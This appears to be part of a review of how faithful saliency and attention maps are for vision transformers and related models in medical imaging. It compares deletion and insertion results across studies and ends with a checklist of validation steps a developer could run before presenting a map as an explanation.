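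A ViT processes a set of tokens, so a program can remove a patch by dropping its token, without filling the gap. When Jain and colleagues did this, their ViT mostly kept its prediction or gave a related one, and its own explanations clearly outperformed random ones. Attention masking has the same effect inside the attention formula. It sets the term exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) to zero for every removed patch *j*, so no token receives anything from that patch and the remaining weights still add up to 1. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, the removal of the annotation-reading head was complicated by the possibility that other heads supplied the same information. Masking a patch in every layer and head rules this out.

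### Blood cells and breast ultrasound

Barekatain and Glocker applied deletion and insertion to four transformers that they had fine-tuned with labels. Only the DINO encoder had self-supervised pretraining, which used photographs. They tested 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images, masking pixels instead of tokens. Each table cell lists the deletion score, then the insertion score.

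| Model | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, gradient rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

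DINO with Grad-CAM had the best scores on both collections, with 0.27 for deletion and 0.75 for insertion on blood cells. In Barekatain and Glocker's own figures, gradient attention rollout scored better than Grad-CAM in five of the sixteen comparisons, including deletion for the ViT and Swin on both collections. This contradicts their statement that Grad-CAM outperformed rollout across all four models.

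The results are decent evidence that Grad-CAM beats gradient rollout for this DINO model, because that comparison keeps the model fixed. They are weaker evidence that self-supervised pretraining makes a model easier to explain. The four networks differ in size and design as well as pretraining, and each reacts differently to masked pixels. Barekatain and Glocker report no results for masking pixels in random order, which would help to separate these effects. DINO had the best-scoring maps but was the least accurate model on blood cells, at 97.0% compared with 98.7% for the ViT.

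### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the results depend on how patches are removed. They used a Medical Slice Transformer with a self-supervised DINOv3 encoder, trained with labels to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. On a test set of 116 scans, they compared seven mapping methods with a random order, and removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or attention masking. The methods included HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

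| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were painted black, Grad-CAM beat a random removal order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. When patches were removed by attention masking instead, Grad-CAM's lead over random grew to 0.176. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two methods. The lead grew because masking random patches did much less damage than painting them black.

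The black patches were set to ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans. All the scores with black patches lie between 0.346 and 0.358. A model that gave the same answer for every scan would average exactly one third across the three classes, so a few black patches were probably enough to make this model's answers nearly constant. A developer who had run only this version of the test would have concluded that none of the maps was useful.

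The ranking of the best methods also depends on how much of the deletion test is scored. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on the full test with attention masking. Over the first 30% of removals, which cover the regions a viewer would notice most, rollout scored slightly better (0.110 against 0.117), although the confidence intervals overlap.

### How much of the lead comes from knowing the class

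Last-layer attention scored 0.407 for deletion with attention masking, clearly better than random but worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. Grad-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because its map for one class can leave out regions that support another. If one region of a scan supports "malignant" and another supports "benign", an attention map may rank both highly. Removing the "benign" region can then raise the model's confidence in "malignant", which worsens the attention map's deletion score even if the model uses both regions.

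To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues removed the class information from the gradient-based maps by averaging them over the three classes. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score, both with attention masking.

| Map | For one class | Not tied to a class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 / 0.637 | 0.475 / 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 / 0.621 | 0.409 / 0.537 |
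| HiResCAM | 0.417 / 0.583 | 0.421 / 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 / 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 / 0.565 |

Without class information, Grad-CAM fell behind last-layer attention and was not much better than a random order, which scored 0.512 and 0.505. HiResCAM barely changed in deletion, but gradient attention rollout lost its lead there and fell behind in insertion. Class information therefore seems to explain much of the gradient-based maps' advantage. Removing it probably didn't cause the whole drop, because the averaged maps also used the absolute size of the gradients. Evidence for and against a class no longer cancelled out, which alone could have made some maps worse.

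The class-specific scores are the relevant ones for a doctor who wants to know why a model called a scan malignant, and Grad-CAM does have an advantage on them. The averaged scores address the narrower question of whether gradients locate important regions better than attention does when neither is used to explain a diagnosis, and in this study gradients generally did not.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. It did better on malignant cases, with an AUC of 0.81, although it found only 53% of them. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map should be faithful to a model whether or not the model is any good. That is correct, but a better classifier might use more localised evidence, which could change the ranking of the methods.

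### Why Grad-CAM wins here and loses against doctors' boxes

When Chung and colleagues compared maps with doctors' boxes, Grad-CAM usually came last. The two results are compatible, partly because the tests measure different things. If a model relied on a chest drain, a faithful map would score well on deletion but overlap poorly with the disease. The scores can also differ because deletion uses the whole ranking of the patches, whereas a hit depends only on the brightest point. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant scan, Grad-CAM highlighted the lesion but was more diffuse than the other class-specific maps. A diffuse map can rank patches well even if its brightest point is in the wrong place.

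The studies also use "Grad-CAM" for different calculations. Chung and colleagues computed it from the last attention layer. Poolpol and colleagues describe a version that treats the patch tokens as feature maps, which gives it information that attention weights lack. The models also differed in their encoders, training data and handling of MRI slices. Neither study ran both kinds of test on the same maps, which would help show how much each difference matters.

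### An audit of models that answer questions about X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention in medical vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about an image. They mainly studied MedGemma, which has 4 billion parameters. They covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then correlated these effects with the attention from the last word of the question to each patch.

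On the PadChest collection, the rank correlation between attention and how much each patch mattered was −0.098 for the basic MedGemma model, and it stayed negative in the fine-tuned versions. On a second collection, VinDr-CXR, it was +0.061. Both figures are close to zero, so attention was a very poor guide to which patches mattered, and the negative figure doesn't show that MedGemma attends to the regions it uses least. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it hardly relied on the image and a map had little to show.

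Integrated gradients had the same problem as attention. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the size of each effect, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the preference, the correlation on PadChest was −0.263 for attention and −0.276 for integrated gradients. Heavily weighted patches with little content, like those with high-norm tokens in a ViT, could produce these negative correlations, but the audit did not include a check for them.

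As a control, the researchers used two convolutional networks trained with labels to classify X-rays. Grad-CAM maps from both networks matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, so the localisation checks could detect a good map. The control is incomplete because the paper reports no correlation between these maps and the effects of covering patches. In an insertion test, one of the classifiers scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. The difference of 0.024 was statistically significant but no larger than the upper limit the paper gives for the vision-language models.

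The audit provides little evidence about image-only self-supervised encoders because it measured attention from a word to image patches inside a language model, not from a class token to patches inside an image encoder. A language model can also answer from the wording of the question or from what is common in its training data, which a linear head on an image encoder cannot do. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that medical models of this kind could attend to nearly the same places in two versions of a scan but answer correctly for only one of them. The audit's procedure can still be applied to image encoders, by covering the patches of a scan one by one and comparing the effects with a ViT's attention map.

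### Training attention to be faithful

Some researchers try to make attention more informative during training instead of testing it afterwards. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) does this for the aggregators that combine patches of a pathology slide. It adds a second attention branch, called the counterfactual branch, which must weight the patches in almost the same way as the usual branch while giving much less support to the correct diagnosis. The two branches share the patch vectors and classifier, so any difference between their predictions comes from the attention.

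The training error has three parts:

*L* = *L*_class + *αL*_diff + *λL*_div

*L*_class penalises wrong diagnoses from the main branch, and *L*_div penalises differences between the two branches' attention scores. *L*_diff is small when the main branch scores the correct class much higher than the counterfactual branch does. Suppose the main branch gives a tumour slide scores of 2 for "tumour" and 0 for "benign", and the counterfactual branch gives 0 and 1. The differences are 2 and −1, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.95 for "tumour", giving an error of about 0.05. If the branches gave identical scores, the error would be 0.69.

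Chraki and colleagues first tested the method on sets of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported or contradicted each label. In one task, the score for finding both kinds of evidence rose from 53.1 with ordinary attention to 89.7 with their method. The score for supporting evidence alone was 86.8 with either method, so all of the gain came from adding a second map for contradicting evidence. In a second task, where the meaning of a digit depended on the others in the set, the score for supporting evidence also rose, from 76.9 to 85.7.

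The researchers took real slides that the model had classified correctly and removed patches in order of importance. They didn't need to choose something to paint over the patches, because an aggregator accepts any number of patches. Confidence fell smoothly with CAR-MIL but not with ordinary attention. It fell in a similar way with CIA-MIL, an older method that was less accurate at diagnosis. For CAR-MIL, "importance" meant the difference between the two branches' attention, so the result supports a map of that difference more than the main attention map alone. A perfect ranking would not necessarily produce a smooth fall, because if the last patches removed are evidence against the diagnosis, confidence should rise again.

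CAR-MIL changes only the aggregator. The encoder is a fixed pathology model, and the training does not make the encoder's attention or its use of the pixels within a patch any clearer. The method also does not discourage shortcuts, so the main branch could still learn to highlight ink marks that happened to predict the diagnosis.

### Checks before showing a map

No study offers a pass mark that would carry over from one model to another. A developer who wants to present a map as the explanation of a diagnosis could reasonably require the following, using the finished model and scans like those it will receive in practice:

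1. The map changes when the developer scrambles the head, and also when they scramble the encoder. The developer compares these changes with the usual variation between retrained heads and between different patients.
2. In deletion and insertion tests, the map beats a random order, an edge detector and an average map that is the same for every patient.
3. Its lead survives at least two ways of removing patches. For a transformer, one of these should be attention masking.
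4. Removing the regions highlighted for pneumothorax lowers the pneumothorax score more than removing those highlighted for an enlarged heart. If it makes no difference, the map is not specific to the diagnosis.
5. The developer trains one copy of the model to rely on a planted marker and another to ignore it. The map highlights the marker for the first copy and not for the second.
6. On the scan that the doctor is viewing, replacing the highlighted region with realistic tissue changes the diagnosis score. A good average over a test set does not guarantee this for one patient, as the wide spread in Komorowski and colleagues' results suggests.

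The fourth and sixth checks do not apply as written to an encoder without a head, and the deletion and insertion tests have to measure how much the representation changes. If a map passes with these changes, its caption should not mention a diagnosis.
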